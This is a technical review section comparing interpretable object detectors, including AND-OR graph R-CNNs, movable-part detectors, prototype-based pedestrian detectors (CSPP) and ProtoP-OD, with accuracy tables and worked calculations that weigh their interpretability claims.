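An earlier version was easier to follow because a person could calculate exactly how much each part contributed to the class score. *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2017) used R-FCN, a two-stage detector in which each grid cell has its own score map for every class. Each terminal node produced class scores directly, and the final score for a class was the average over the chosen parts. A separate branch still computed the box.

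However, this version was biased towards many small parts when scores were positive. Its AND-nodes added the scores of the two pieces, and it divided by the number of parts only after the tree was complete. Two halves with scores of 0.3 each would be chosen over a whole region with a score of 0.5, because their sum is 0.6. The 2019 version removes this bias by averaging, but because of its additional fully connected layer, the parts' contributions no longer simply add up.

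The 2017 version matched its baseline on VOC 2007, with 82.1 mAP against 82.0. It took 0.25 to 1.3 seconds per image, depending on the graph, compared with 0.36 for the baseline. The full graph for a 7×7 grid was too slow to train, so Wu and colleagues used a coarser one in which every part had to be at least two cells wide and high.

### Accuracy and the test with fewer parts

In 2019, Wu and Song compared three ways of using the value network. The first weights all parts by their values. The second keeps only the k parts with the highest values, where k can equal the number of grid cells, which for a 5×5 grid would be 25 of the 225 parts. The third removes the top k parts during training to make the network explore others. All versions had a ResNet-101 backbone.

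| Detector | VOC 2007 (mAP at IoU 0.5) | COCO (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 82.1 | 38.5 |
| 3×3 graph, all parts weighted | 81.9 | – |
| 3×3 graph, top k kept | 81.2 | – |
| 3×3 graph, top k removed | 81.4 | – |
| 5×5 graph, all parts weighted | 82.1 | 38.2 |
| 5×5 graph, top k kept | 80.4 | 37.0 |
| 5×5 graph, top k removed | 81.4 | 38.0 |
| 7×7 graph, all parts weighted | 81.7 | – |
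| 7×7 graph, top k kept | 81.2 | – |
| 7×7 graph, top k removed | 81.7 | – |

The best version matched the baseline on VOC and scored 0.3 points lower on COCO. Wu and Song had not tuned all the training settings, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. But keeping only the top parts gave the lowest score in all four comparisons, and with the 5×5 graph it lowered the score by 1.7 points on VOC and 1.5 on COCO.

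Keeping only the parts with the highest values did a lot of harm, while removing them did little. This is the opposite of what we would expect if those parts carried most of the evidence, so sparse explanations, which list only the few most important parts, can mislead. A likely reason for this result is that the parts overlap heavily. A dog's head lies inside dozens of rectangles, so after 25 of them are removed, others still contain the head. When only the top 25 are kept, they may all cluster around the head and leave the rest of the box blank.

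The number of parts alone doesn't explain the loss. A parse tree for a 5×5 grid never has more than 25 parts, and the version with weighted parts did well with 25, although those parts covered the whole box. Wu and Song also trained each version separately, so each could adapt to the parts it received, and the comparison doesn't show the effect of deleting parts from one fixed network. They suspect that removing parts outright is too harsh and suggest a softer selection.

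### How much a person can read

North Carolina State University's *New Framework Makes AI Systems More Transparent Without Sacrificing Performance*, a press release about the 2019 paper, presents the detector as a significant step towards transparent AI. The title is roughly right about accuracy, but the evidence for transparency consists of example pictures that show the chosen parts as rectangles drawn over cats and other objects.

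Wu and Song did not measure any aspect of interpretability, and they name this as a main limitation. They also concede that the "meaningfulness" of the learned graph is not easy to interpret. The example pictures come from the versions trained with the top parts removed, which scored between 81.4 and 81.7 on VOC, not from the version that matched the baseline.

Wu and Song consider a detector more interpretable if it can recover something that its training labels left out, such as a person's pose when the labels contain only boxes. They could have tested this by comparing the chosen rectangles with hand-marked heads and legs, as Zhang and colleagues did for their part filters. Wu and Song also propose two further criteria, that the parts should stay the same when the image changes slightly and that objects of one class should share a small number of layouts. They suggest adding both to the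 training objective but leave this to future work.

The design also limits what the parts can mean. A terminal node stands for a position in the box, such as the top two rows, not a kind of thing, so the same node can cover a cat's head in one box and a bus's roof in another. A parse tree shows how the head divided the box, but not what it found in each part. The features of a part are 20 unlabelled numbers, which the last fully connected layer can combine in any way. The choice of parts is genuinely interpretable by design, because the head uses only those parts, but the step from the parts to "cat, 0.98" is as opaque as in Faster R-CNN.

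### DP-FCN2.0 and parts that move

Mordan, Thome and colleagues in France brought parts back for a different reason, to improve accuracy, in *End-to-End Learning of Latent Deformable Part-based Representations for Object Detection*. They started from R-FCN, which averages the class scores of 7×7 cells in each region. In their first detector, DP-FCN (2017), each of the 49 cells became a part that can move from its place in the grid to find a higher score. As in deformable part models, the detector subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared distance the part moves.

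Its successor, DP-FCN2.0, chooses all the movements together, so that neighbouring parts tend to move in similar ways. It also combines the movements with each part's own estimate of the box to predict the final box. With a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC 2007, the results were:

| Detector | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 | Average over IoU 0.5–0.95 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FCN | 74.1 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 0.17 |
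| DP-FCN | 76.1 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 0.30 |
| DP-FCN2.0 | 76.5 | 45.3 | 43.2 | 0.49 |

The movable parts mainly helped the detector recognise objects. On their own, they raised the score at IoU 0.5 by 1.7 points but lowered it at 0.75 by 0.6, because the box predictor did not receive the parts' movements as input. Adding this input more than made up for the loss. With a larger backbone and several common refinements, DP-FCN2.0 reached 83.3 on VOC 2007, then the best result for a detector trained only on VOC images. On COCO it scored 34.8, above R-FCN's 31.5 but below the 39.1 of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector of the same period.

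These gains don't show that readability improves accuracy. R-FCN is the special case of DP-FCN in which the penalty is so high that no part moves. Movable parts therefore give the network more freedom, whereas the argument about shrinking sets of functions is about constraining the network.

Mordan and colleagues did not aim for readability, but their class score is easier to trace than Wu and Song's because it is the average of 49 part scores, and each part has a visible position. However, a list of 49 small rectangles is a poor explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that the parts do not consistently correspond to meaningful ones such as heads or legs. They argue that parts defined by people may be easier to interpret but are probably not the best for detection.

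### Later work on parts

The AND-OR detector has had few direct successors. A survey of explainable detectors, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), lists just one other method in its graph-based category, which models the spatial relations between an object's components.

*A Grammatical Compositional Model for Video Action Detection* (2023) describes the closest successor, which detects actions in video. The lowest nodes of its graph come from detected people and objects, so their meaning is clear from the start. The operations above them are harder to read than Wu and Song's because an AND-node passes its inputs through a small two-layer network instead of averaging them, and an OR-node takes a weighted sum of all its options instead of picking one. Wu and Song had also planned to look for new operations to raise accuracy. If such operations replace the average and the maximum, a person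 can no longer redo the calculation by hand.

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) uses a graph with only two levels. Each class has several typical poses, each pose combines learned parts, and the best-fitting pose determines the score. The paper focuses on partly hidden objects. It criticises earlier AND-OR graphs for needing detailed supervision or being hard to interpret, and reports that two levels are enough for good performance on standard datasets.

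AND-OR graphs also serve as post-hoc explanations. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes a method that mines part patterns from a trained network and arranges them in an AND-OR graph. Wu and Song's parse tree is guaranteed only to be part of the detector's computation, and the mined graph lacks that guarantee because the original network does not use it to compute its output.

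Newer work has made more progress on measurement. *Dictionary-based Framework for Interpretable and Consistent Object Parsing* (2025) compares the object parts outlined by its system, CoCal, with labelled ones. On the PartImageNet dataset, CoCal's average IoU for parts was 67.8% with a ResNet-50 backbone, against 65.8% for the strongest earlier system in the comparison.

*DisParQ* (October 2026) tests learned part concepts in two ways that would also work for a parse tree. First, people rated how consistently each concept marked the same part, then tried to find that part in a new image, choosing the correct region out of four 69% of the time. Second, the researchers removed one concept at a time and measured how far the class score fell. The four most important concepts accounted for 56% to 100% of the total fall, so a short list of parts can cover most of the evidence in this system, unlike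 in Wu and Song's detector. However, DisParQ explains class predictions and does not output boxes.

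## A pedestrian detector that compares image locations with learned prototypes

Prototypes can show what a detector found at each location, which Wu and Song's parse trees do not show. A prototype is a learned vector that stands for a typical feature pattern, such as the head of one species of bird, and the network decides by measuring how closely each image location matches it. Researchers first used prototypes in image classifiers. In 2021, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster added them to a pedestrian detector, which they called CSPP, in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*. Feifel and Bonarens worked for the carmaker Opel and wanted a detector whose safety they could argue for part by part.

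### ProtoPNet

CSPP takes its prototypes from ProtoPNet, a classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Their main test was to tell 200 species of bird apart. ProtoPNet works in four steps:

1. An ordinary backbone and two additional layers turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers, for example 128, that describes one patch of the image.
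2. Each species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance D to every cell and converts it into a similarity score, log((D + 1)/(D + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The result is a prototype map with 49 scores.
3. The network keeps only the highest score on each map.
4. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

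In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 on one of that species' prototypes and its wing scored 4.4 on another, so a person can follow the decision by reading the scores.

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes learn together while the last layer stays fixed, with each prototype weighted +1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. Training minimises two losses in addition to the usual classification error. The cluster loss is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all images. The separation loss is minus the same quantity for the prototypes of all other species. If the smallest squared distance for a sparrow image is 0.2 among sparrow prototypes and 0.9 among the others, the image contributes 0.2 to the cluster loss and −0.9 to the separation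 loss. Lowering both losses moves patches towards prototypes of the correct species and away from those of other species.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its map to the size of that image and crop the image to the smallest rectangle that contains the map's highest 5% of values.

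Projection can change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the leading species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of 14 to 16 points, more than the combined score of the woodpecker's head and wing.

The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, so the network rarely classifies a bird as a sparrow on the grounds that it doesn't look like a gull.

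The effect on accuracy depended on the backbone:

| Backbone | Ordinary network (%) | ProtoPNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

The two weakest networks gained accuracy, and the other four lost up to 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it also tripled the number of prototypes a reader has to look through.

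*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts. Later tests have cast doubt on the third reason.

ProtoPNet has two limitations that must be fixed before it can work as a detector. It keeps only the highest score on each map, which discards the positions and all but one of the matches. It is also more accurate when it is given the bird's location. The figures above are for photographs that Chen and colleagues cropped using hand-drawn boxes, and the three networks they tested scored four to six points lower on uncropped photographs.

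### Reading a box off two maps

The other half of CSPP is CSP, a pedestrian and face detector that Liu, Hasan and Liao (2019) describe in *Center and Scale Prediction*. CSP uses no anchors or region proposals. Its ResNet-50 backbone produces feature maps with one cell for every 4×4 pixels, and the detection head turns these into two more maps. The centre map gives the probability that the centre of a pedestrian lies in each cell. The scale map gives the logarithm of that pedestrian's height. CSP does not need to predict the width, because every pedestrian box in its training data is 0.41 times as wide as it is high.

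For a street photograph of 2048×1024 pixels, both maps have 512×256 cells. If the centre map has a peak of 0.94 in column 150 and row 100, the box's centre is 4 × 150 = 600 pixels from the left edge and 4 × 100 = 400 pixels from the top. If the scale map has the value 5.3 in the same cell, the box's height is e^5.3, or about 200 pixels, and its width is 0.41 × 200 = 82 pixels. The box runs from 559 to 641 horizontally and from 300 to 500 vertically, with a confidence of 0.94. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate boxes.

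An optional third map, the offset map, corrects the position within a cell. If the true centre is 602 pixels from the left, the exact column is 602/4 = 150.5, and the offset map should hold the missing 0.5. The correction matters mainly when a test requires an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

During training, only one cell per pedestrian counts as the correct centre, although its neighbours are nearly right. CSP therefore uses a bell curve around the centre to reduce the penalty for responses close to it. Where the curve is at half its full height, the penalty for a wrong response is one sixteenth (0.5⁴) of what it would be far from the centre.

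Liu and colleagues also trained versions that located the top or the bottom of each pedestrian instead of the centre. Both missed more people, probably because the features at the centre cover the whole body. This also makes the centre map harder to interpret, since it shows exactly where the detector found someone but not which features of the person produced the peak.

### The log-average miss rate

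Pedestrian detectors usually report a miss rate instead of mAP. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that the detector fails to find, so lower is better. A detector can always reduce it by accepting boxes with lower confidence, at the price of more false alarms. The standard score, which Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) set out in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, therefore combines the miss rates at nine levels of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image:

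log-average miss rate = exp[(log m₁ + … + log m₉)/9]

This is the geometric mean of the nine rates. With only two levels and miss rates of 20% and 5%, it would be √(20 × 5) = 10%.

CityPersons, a common benchmark, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of street scenes. Its main measure is the miss rate on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and at least 65% visible. CSP had the lowest miss rate, 11.0%, in Liu and colleagues' 2019 comparison of detectors tested at the original image size. By 2022, a detector called F2DNet had reached 8.7%.

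### How CSPP uses prototypes

CSPP keeps CSP's backbone and scale map and computes the centre map in a new way. The backbone's output passes through a function that limits every value to between 0 and 1, so each cell has 256 numbers in that range. The detector then compares the cell with four prototypes, each of which is also a list of 256 numbers. For each prototype, it calculates the distance d, this time not squared, and the similarity

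s = log((d + 1)/(d + 0.0001))

An exact match, with d = 0, gives a similarity of 9.21. The similarity falls to 2.40 at d = 0.1, 0.69 at d = 1, and 0.06 at d = 16, the largest possible distance. Feifel and colleagues plot similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 for their trained detector. By the formula, those correspond to distances from about 10 down to 1, so even the cells that count as pedestrians are far from identical to any prototype.

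The detector therefore needs a threshold for what counts as close. A batch normalisation layer uses the average similarity in the training data as this threshold, subtracting it from each similarity and dividing the result by the standard deviation. If a prototype's average is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 becomes +3 and a similarity of 0.1 becomes −1. When the prototype has a positive weight, similarities above the average count in favour of a pedestrian and those below it count against.

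Finally, the detector takes a weighted sum of the four results and converts it into a probability. If the results are 3, 1, −0.5 and 0 and the weights are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 2.7, which gives a confidence of 0.94. A person can see from the terms of the sum that the first prototype contributed most of the evidence.

The training losses resemble ProtoPNet's, with "pedestrian" and "background" in place of the bird species. The cluster loss reduces the distance between the prototypes and the cells at pedestrians' centres, and the separation loss increases the distance between the prototypes and background cells.

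However, CSPP omits projection, so each prototype remains a list of 256 numbers that isn't tied to a training patch. An engineer can look up which pedestrians are closest to a prototype, but the detector doesn't use those pedestrians for comparison. The cluster loss also pulls every pedestrian towards all four prototypes and doesn't require the prototypes to represent different things. Feifel and colleagues say the prototypes represent different types of pedestrian, but they don't identify the types.

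### Safety requirements for a neural network

CSPP was mainly meant to support a safety argument. Feifel and colleagues borrowed their method from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. Developers following the standard break each high-level requirement into low-level ones and link each of these, in both directions, to the source code that implements it. Neural networks fit this scheme badly because their source code describes only the architecture and the training, while their behaviour depends on millions of learned weights.

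Feifel and colleagues therefore also link requirements to groups of learned weights that have an identifiable job. Their high-level requirement is that the detector's latent space, meaning the 256 numbers in each cell, must be interpretable. They divide this into six low-level requirements:

| Low-level requirement | Learned part that implements it |
|---|---|
| The latent space has an explicit structure | Prototypes |
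| Each cell learns features that describe a pedestrian's centre | Prototypes |
| Confidence scores come from an interpretable reasoning process | Prototypes |
| The threshold for accepting a detection comes from statistics on the training data | Prototypes and batch normalisation |
| A linear step combines the outputs of the prototypes | Prototypes and the weights of the centre map |
| The height comes from the same latent space | Prototypes and the weights of the scale map |

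These links help find the part responsible for a problem, but they do not show that the part works. None of the six requirements limits how many pedestrians the detector may miss. The fourth requirement is only partly met, because the evaluation also discards all boxes with a confidence below 0.1, a threshold the researchers chose themselves. The sixth has an indirect link to the prototypes, because the scale map does not use the similarities.

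Feifel and colleagues plotted cells from the first 16 validation images in two dimensions as evidence that training had structured the latent space. Cells of correctly detected pedestrians clustered around the prototypes, background cells lay further out, and errors tended to fall in between. Such a plot can help engineers diagnose why a pedestrian was missed. A cell far from every prototype suggests a problem with the features, but if the cell is close to one, the detector may only have given the pedestrian a badly sized box. Reducing each cell's 256 numbers to two distorts distances, however, and 16 images are a small sample. The researchers call their evidence qualitative and say that a conclusive safety argument would need measurable tests for each requirement.

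### Whether the prototypes helped

Feifel and colleagues compared CSPP with the published results for CSP and with a simplified CSP that they trained themselves. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent on CityPersons:

| Detector | Reasonable subset | Less than 65% visible | Small pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP with offset map | 11.00 | 49.30 | 16.00 |
| CSP without offset map | 11.40 | 49.90 | 18.20 |
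| Simplified CSP | 14.90 | 53.85 | 21.18 |
| CSPP, one prototype | 14.72 | 52.31 | 19.82 |
| CSPP, four prototypes | 13.78 | 49.18 | 20.68 |

Whether interpretability helped or hurt detection depends on the baseline. Using four prototypes reduced the miss rate by 1.1 points compared with the simplified CSP but increased it by 2.8 points compared with the full CSP. The paper gives the simplified CSP's miss rate as 15.52% in the text and 14.90% in the table. With the higher figure, the improvement would be 1.7 points.

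The simplified CSP is the closer match to CSPP. It leaves out the offset map and the averaging of the network's weights during training, and the researchers applied the same confidence threshold to both detectors. However, it seems to be a weak baseline. Removing the offset map worsened Liu and colleagues' result by only 0.4 points, so another 3.5 points remain unexplained. The lack of weight averaging may account for some of them, as may the confidence threshold, which is ten times as high as Liu and colleagues' and discards boxes that could have lowered the miss rate at the higher levels of false alarms.

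The later evaluation study, first presented in 2022, also suggests that a better baseline was possible. In it, Feifel and colleagues trained a detector 11 times with CSP's feature layers and an offset map, and got an average miss rate of 11.0%. They used the same validation images to pick the best version from each run and to score it, so the scores are somewhat optimistic, but probably not by several points.

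The average score of those 11 runs had a 95% confidence interval of 10.7 to 11.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points between runs. Two runs of the same design would then typically differ by about half a point. If the detectors of 2021 varied as much, the 0.2-point advantage of a single prototype could easily be due to chance. The 1.1-point advantage of four prototypes is more likely to be real, but each design has only one reported score. A better test would add prototypes to the full CSP and repeat the training several times.

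The comparison also provides little evidence about whether a readability constraint must reduce accuracy, because CSPP's centre map is not a restricted version of CSP's. Neither detector head can exactly reproduce the other's boundary between pedestrians and background. CSP takes a weighted sum of 256 features, so its boundary is flat. With one prototype, CSPP accepts every cell whose features lie within a certain distance of a point, so its boundary is a sphere.

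The miss rate on the reasonable subset is a poor measure for a safety argument. The evaluation study found that distant pedestrians dominate the subset, and that it can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. The researchers therefore separately scored clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the braking distance they calculated for a car at 30 km/h. One detector had a higher miss rate than the CSP type overall (11.6% against 11.0%) but a lower one on these nearby pedestrians (4.5% against 5.2%). Feifel and colleagues did not report such a breakdown for CSPP.

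### What stays opaque in CSPP

A person can trace a CSPP detection's confidence to four distances, its position to a peak on the centre map, and its width to a fixed ratio. But the backbone that computes the 256 features is as opaque as in CSP, so a person cannot tell what the distances measure, even though they are exact.

The predicted height is also opaque, because the detector computes the scale map as a weighted sum of the 256 features, without using the prototype maps. Suppose the detector finds the exact centre of a 200-pixel pedestrian but predicts a height of 120 pixels. The predicted box lies inside the true one, so the IoU is (120/200)² = 0.36. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as missed even though the prototype maps look correct.

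*Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), a later paper by the same group, replaces the free prototypes with vectors for predefined body parts. The detector labels the parts of each pedestrian by their distances from these vectors, so engineers can test whether it recognises, say, a leg. The paper describes the box prediction as non-interpretable.

The body-part vectors may also help a detector adapt to new conditions. In 2023, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster reported that detectors which classify by distance generalised better from computer-generated training images to real ones. Feifel's dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), presents the body-part design as a way to support a safety argument. It also discusses road-vehicle standards, including ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately without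 having a fault. In one of its examples, adding speckled noise to a photograph made a leading detector miss the pedestrian directly in front of the car. The software had worked as written, so a search for bugs would not have found the problem.

### Faster R-CNN with ProtoPNet

Fernandes, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Explainability for End-to-End Object Detection*, kept closer to the original ProtoPNet and used it as the classifier inside Faster R-CNN. According to *Explaining What Machines See*, a VGG backbone and the usual proposal network supply regions of interest, each as a 7×7 grid with 128 numbers per cell. ProtoPNet's own grid has the same format, so a region of interest can replace the hand-cropped bird photograph. ProtoPNet compares the region with prototypes of each class, such as a car's wheel, and outputs the class. A separate branch of fully connected layers predicts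 the box.

The detector reached an mAP of 69% on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and 66% on GRAZPEDWRI-DX, a set of X-rays of children's wrists. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the prototypes do not seem to reduce performance. Establishing this would require comparing the scores with those of an ordinary Faster R-CNN with the same backbone and training. *Explaining What Machines See* cites an mAP of 93.3% for the one-stage detector YOLOv5 on the same X-rays, but that figure may cover only fractures, so the gap does not reliably measure how much the prototypes reduce performance.

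This design explains more about an object's class than CSPP does, but less about its box. Its classifier distinguishes several kinds of object and can show the training examples behind its prototypes. Ordinary layers produce all four coordinates of the final box, whereas in CSPP they produce only the height.

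## A detection transformer that must describe the image in prototypes

*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) places its prototypes between the backbone and the transformer of a Deformable DETR. The transformer receives information about the image's content only through these prototypes, so the class and all four coordinates of a box depend on them. CSPP and the Faster R-CNN version of ProtoPNet, which place their prototypes later in the network, compute the size of a box without them. The researchers had in mind fields such as medical imaging and materials testing, where an expert has to check a detector's output before acting on it.

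### Four steps at one image location

The new component is called the prototype neck. For a photograph of 1,200×800 pixels, the ResNet-50 backbone outputs a grid of 75×50 = 3,750 locations, one for every 16×16 pixels, with 2,048 numbers at each. The neck handles every location separately, in four steps:

1. Two linear layers, each of which replaces negative results with zero, turn the location's numbers into 256 features.
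2. The neck compares these features with 300 prototypes. A prototype is a list of 256 weights, and its similarity score is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights, plus a constant.
3. The prototypes compete. The neck converts the 300 scores into activations that add up to 1. Each prototype's activations across the image form its prototype map.
4. A last linear layer turns the 300 activations into 256 new numbers, and the transformer receives these instead of the backbone's features.

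Suppose a location on a man's face had only two features, with the values 0.5 and 2. A "head" prototype with weights 1 and 0.75 scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2. A "torso" prototype with weights 2 and 0.25 scores 1.5, and a "tie" prototype with weights −4 and 1 scores 0.

A human chose the names in this example. Before training, the researchers only assign each prototype to one of COCO's 80 classes. The person class gets seven prototypes, and every other class gets three or four. Like CSPP, ProtoP-OD has no projection step, so users have to work out what a prototype stands for by looking at where it activates.

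### Softmax, sparsemax and argmax

The researchers tried three ways of turning scores into activations in the third step. For the scores above, they give:

| Prototype | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Torso | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here the three powers are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, and the head's activation is 7.39/12.87 = 0.57. Because a power of e is never zero, all 300 prototypes are active at every location, most of them very weakly.

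Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, designed sparsemax to produce exact zeros. It subtracts one threshold from all scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining values add up to 1. In the example, two prototypes remain and the threshold is (2 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25. The head gets a weight of 0.75, the torso gets 0.25, and the tie gets 0 because its score is below the threshold.

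Argmax gives the highest score an activation of 1 and all others 0, so the last step can turn each location into only 300 possible vectors, one for each prototype. With softmax or sparsemax, the last step blends several prototypes in proportion to their activations, so the number of possible vectors is unlimited.

### Training through a hard choice

A network that uses argmax is difficult to train. Training calculates how a small change in each number would affect the loss, but a small change in the scores almost never changes which one is highest. If the torso's score rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the head's score is still the highest and the output stays the same. The calculated effect is zero, so training doesn't adjust the scores.

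Rath-Manakidis and colleagues work around this with the straight-through estimator, which applies argmax when computing the network's output but skips it when computing gradients. Suppose the loss would fall if the torso were more active and the head less. The exact gradient for both scores is zero, but the estimator gives each score the gradient of its activation instead. Training then raises the torso's score and lowers the head's, and after enough such steps argmax selects the torso. The researchers also divide this gradient by 100, because they found that training worked acceptably that way.

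Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call it clearly biased. The estimated gradient has the right sign for a single layer, but not necessarily when it passes through several. The method is still used. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that a variant, which replaces the hard choice with a softmax-like function in the backward pass, worked well in practice despite its bias.

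The standard version of ProtoP-OD uses softmax for most training images and in the finished detector. The share of training images that go through argmax instead rises from 0% to 5%. A separate version uses argmax throughout.

### The alignment loss

Nothing so far makes a "person" prototype respond to people. The researchers therefore add an alignment loss, which rewards the prototypes of a class for being active where objects of that class are:

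Loss = (1/D) Σ_d −log(0.001 + share_d)

D is the number of detections that the training procedure has matched to true objects. For each detection d, share_d is the part of the activation inside its box that belongs to prototypes of the correct class. Locations near the centre count more, following a two-dimensional bell curve with standard deviations of one sixth of the box's width and height. For a person 180 pixels wide and 360 high, these are 30 and 60 pixels. About 47% of the total weight falls on the middle ninth of the box, and very little on the corners, which often show background.

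The loss is −log(0.801) = 0.22 if the matching share is 0.8, and −log(0.201) = 1.60 if it is 0.2. The logarithm makes training concentrate on the worst cases, because raising a share from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.40, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.12.

The activations at a location add up to 1, so strengthening the correct class weakens the others. ProtoPNet needed two separate losses to do both.

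The loss treats all prototypes of the correct class alike, so it is equally low whether one "person" prototype covers a whole body or seven divide it into parts. Any division into parts has to come from the detection task. The model also has no prototypes for background. Boxes contain some background, and all activation has to go to some class, so the prototypes of common classes end up covering background too.

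### What each constraint cost in accuracy

The researchers trained each version three times on COCO. The average scores were:

| Detector | mAP |
|---|---|
| Without the prototype neck | 40.0 |
| Neck with softmax, no alignment loss | 38.3 |
| Neck with softmax and alignment loss | 38.0 |
| The same with 150 prototypes instead of 300 | 37.8 |
| Neck with sparsemax | 36.7 |
| Neck with argmax | 33.3 |

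The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.2 points, so the larger differences are unlikely to be chance. The neck lowers the score by 1.7 points, and the alignment loss lowers it by another 0.3. The classification loss improved a little, so the second drop seems to come from slightly worse boxes. Halving the number of prototypes made no clear difference.

Replacing softmax with argmax tests the argument about shrinking sets of functions more cleanly than the earlier detectors did, because the rest of the network stays the same. Multiplying all the scores by a large number makes softmax nearly identical to argmax, so a softmax neck can imitate an argmax neck as closely as desired, but not the reverse. The argument applies only to training error. On new images, the constraint lowered the score by 4.7 points.

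Part of that loss may come from the training method rather than the constraint, because the straight-through signal is biased and 100 times weaker than usual. The researchers also trained detectors with a quarter, half or three quarters of the images passing through argmax. When tested with softmax, these detectors scored 37.1, 36.1 and 34.3. The last score is only one point above that of the pure argmax version, even though the transformer received complete softmax activations during the test, so the information that argmax removes at test time can't be the only cause of the loss. A better way of training the hard choice might recover some of the accuracy.

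The researchers also varied the weight of the alignment loss. Alignment error is the share of activation that belongs to prototypes of the wrong class, measured at the locations to which a detection attends:

| Weight of the alignment loss | Alignment error (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 24.3 | 37.9 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 35.8 |

An error of 96.9% is close to chance, because only about 1% of the prototypes belong to a typical class. A weight of 0.1 cuts the error by more than half without measurably reducing mAP. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 removes another 28 percentage points of error and lowers mAP by 0.8, while raising it from 2 to 8 removes fewer than three points and lowers mAP by 1.7. In this detector, Rudin's claim that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy therefore holds for the first part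 of the range but not for the rest.

The neck also lowers accuracy indirectly, because it works with a single scale, while Deformable DETR normally combines feature maps at several. The comparisons above leave out this loss. In *Deformable DETR* (2020), multi-scale input added 1.7 points overall and 2.9 on small objects, and attention across the scales added another 1.5. With their official code, Zhu, Su and colleagues list 44.5 for the normal version with a ResNet-50 backbone and 41.5 for a single-scale version with the same 16-pixel grid that ProtoP-OD uses. The baseline of 40.0 is lower still, probably in part because Rath-Manakidis and colleagues kept only two layers of the transformer's encoder so that the decoder would work on something close to the prototypes. Someone who replaced a standard Deformable DETR with ProtoP-OD would lose about 6.5 points, of which 2.0 are due to the neck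 in the matched comparison.

Further tuning could narrow these gaps. The researchers chose the settings by trial and error, and one training run took about 40 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

### Reading the maps

A multi-prototype map colours each location in the image according to its most active prototype. So that the map stays legible, only the prototypes most active in the image get their own colours, and all the rest share one extra colour.

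In a photograph of children, separate prototypes mark heads, bodies, ties and the gaps between people. In a picture of a bookcase, different prototypes mark upright books, books lying on their side, and the space above and below them. Several other prototypes in the examples mark borders. Two of the "teddy bear" prototypes follow the edges where the bears overlap, and a "donut" prototype fades between neighbouring donuts even when they touch.

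A detector needs such borders to separate adjacent donuts, because it has to output one box for each. They would be of little use to a classifier, which only has to establish that the picture contains donuts. The maps make this part of the detector's task visible, which is an advantage over a saliency map. They also show that many prototypes are not object parts in the ordinary sense, despite the "prototypical parts" in the paper's title.

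A multi-prototype map describes the whole image. To explain one detection, the researchers multiply each prototype map by the detection's attention map, which is the average of the decoder's attention weights over all its layers. For example, if a location on a head has an attention weight of 0.05 and the head prototype's activation there is 0.6, the product is 0.03. The product map shows strong colours only where the detection's attention weights are high, and the colour indicates the prototype. Because Deformable DETR attends to a few scattered points, the researchers blur the attention map first, so the smooth patches of colour are partly a result of the blurring.

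Product maps are weaker evidence than prototype maps because the encoder mixes information from other locations into each location before the decoder attends to it. A detection that attends to a head may therefore be using information from the feet, even though the product map shows only the head prototype.

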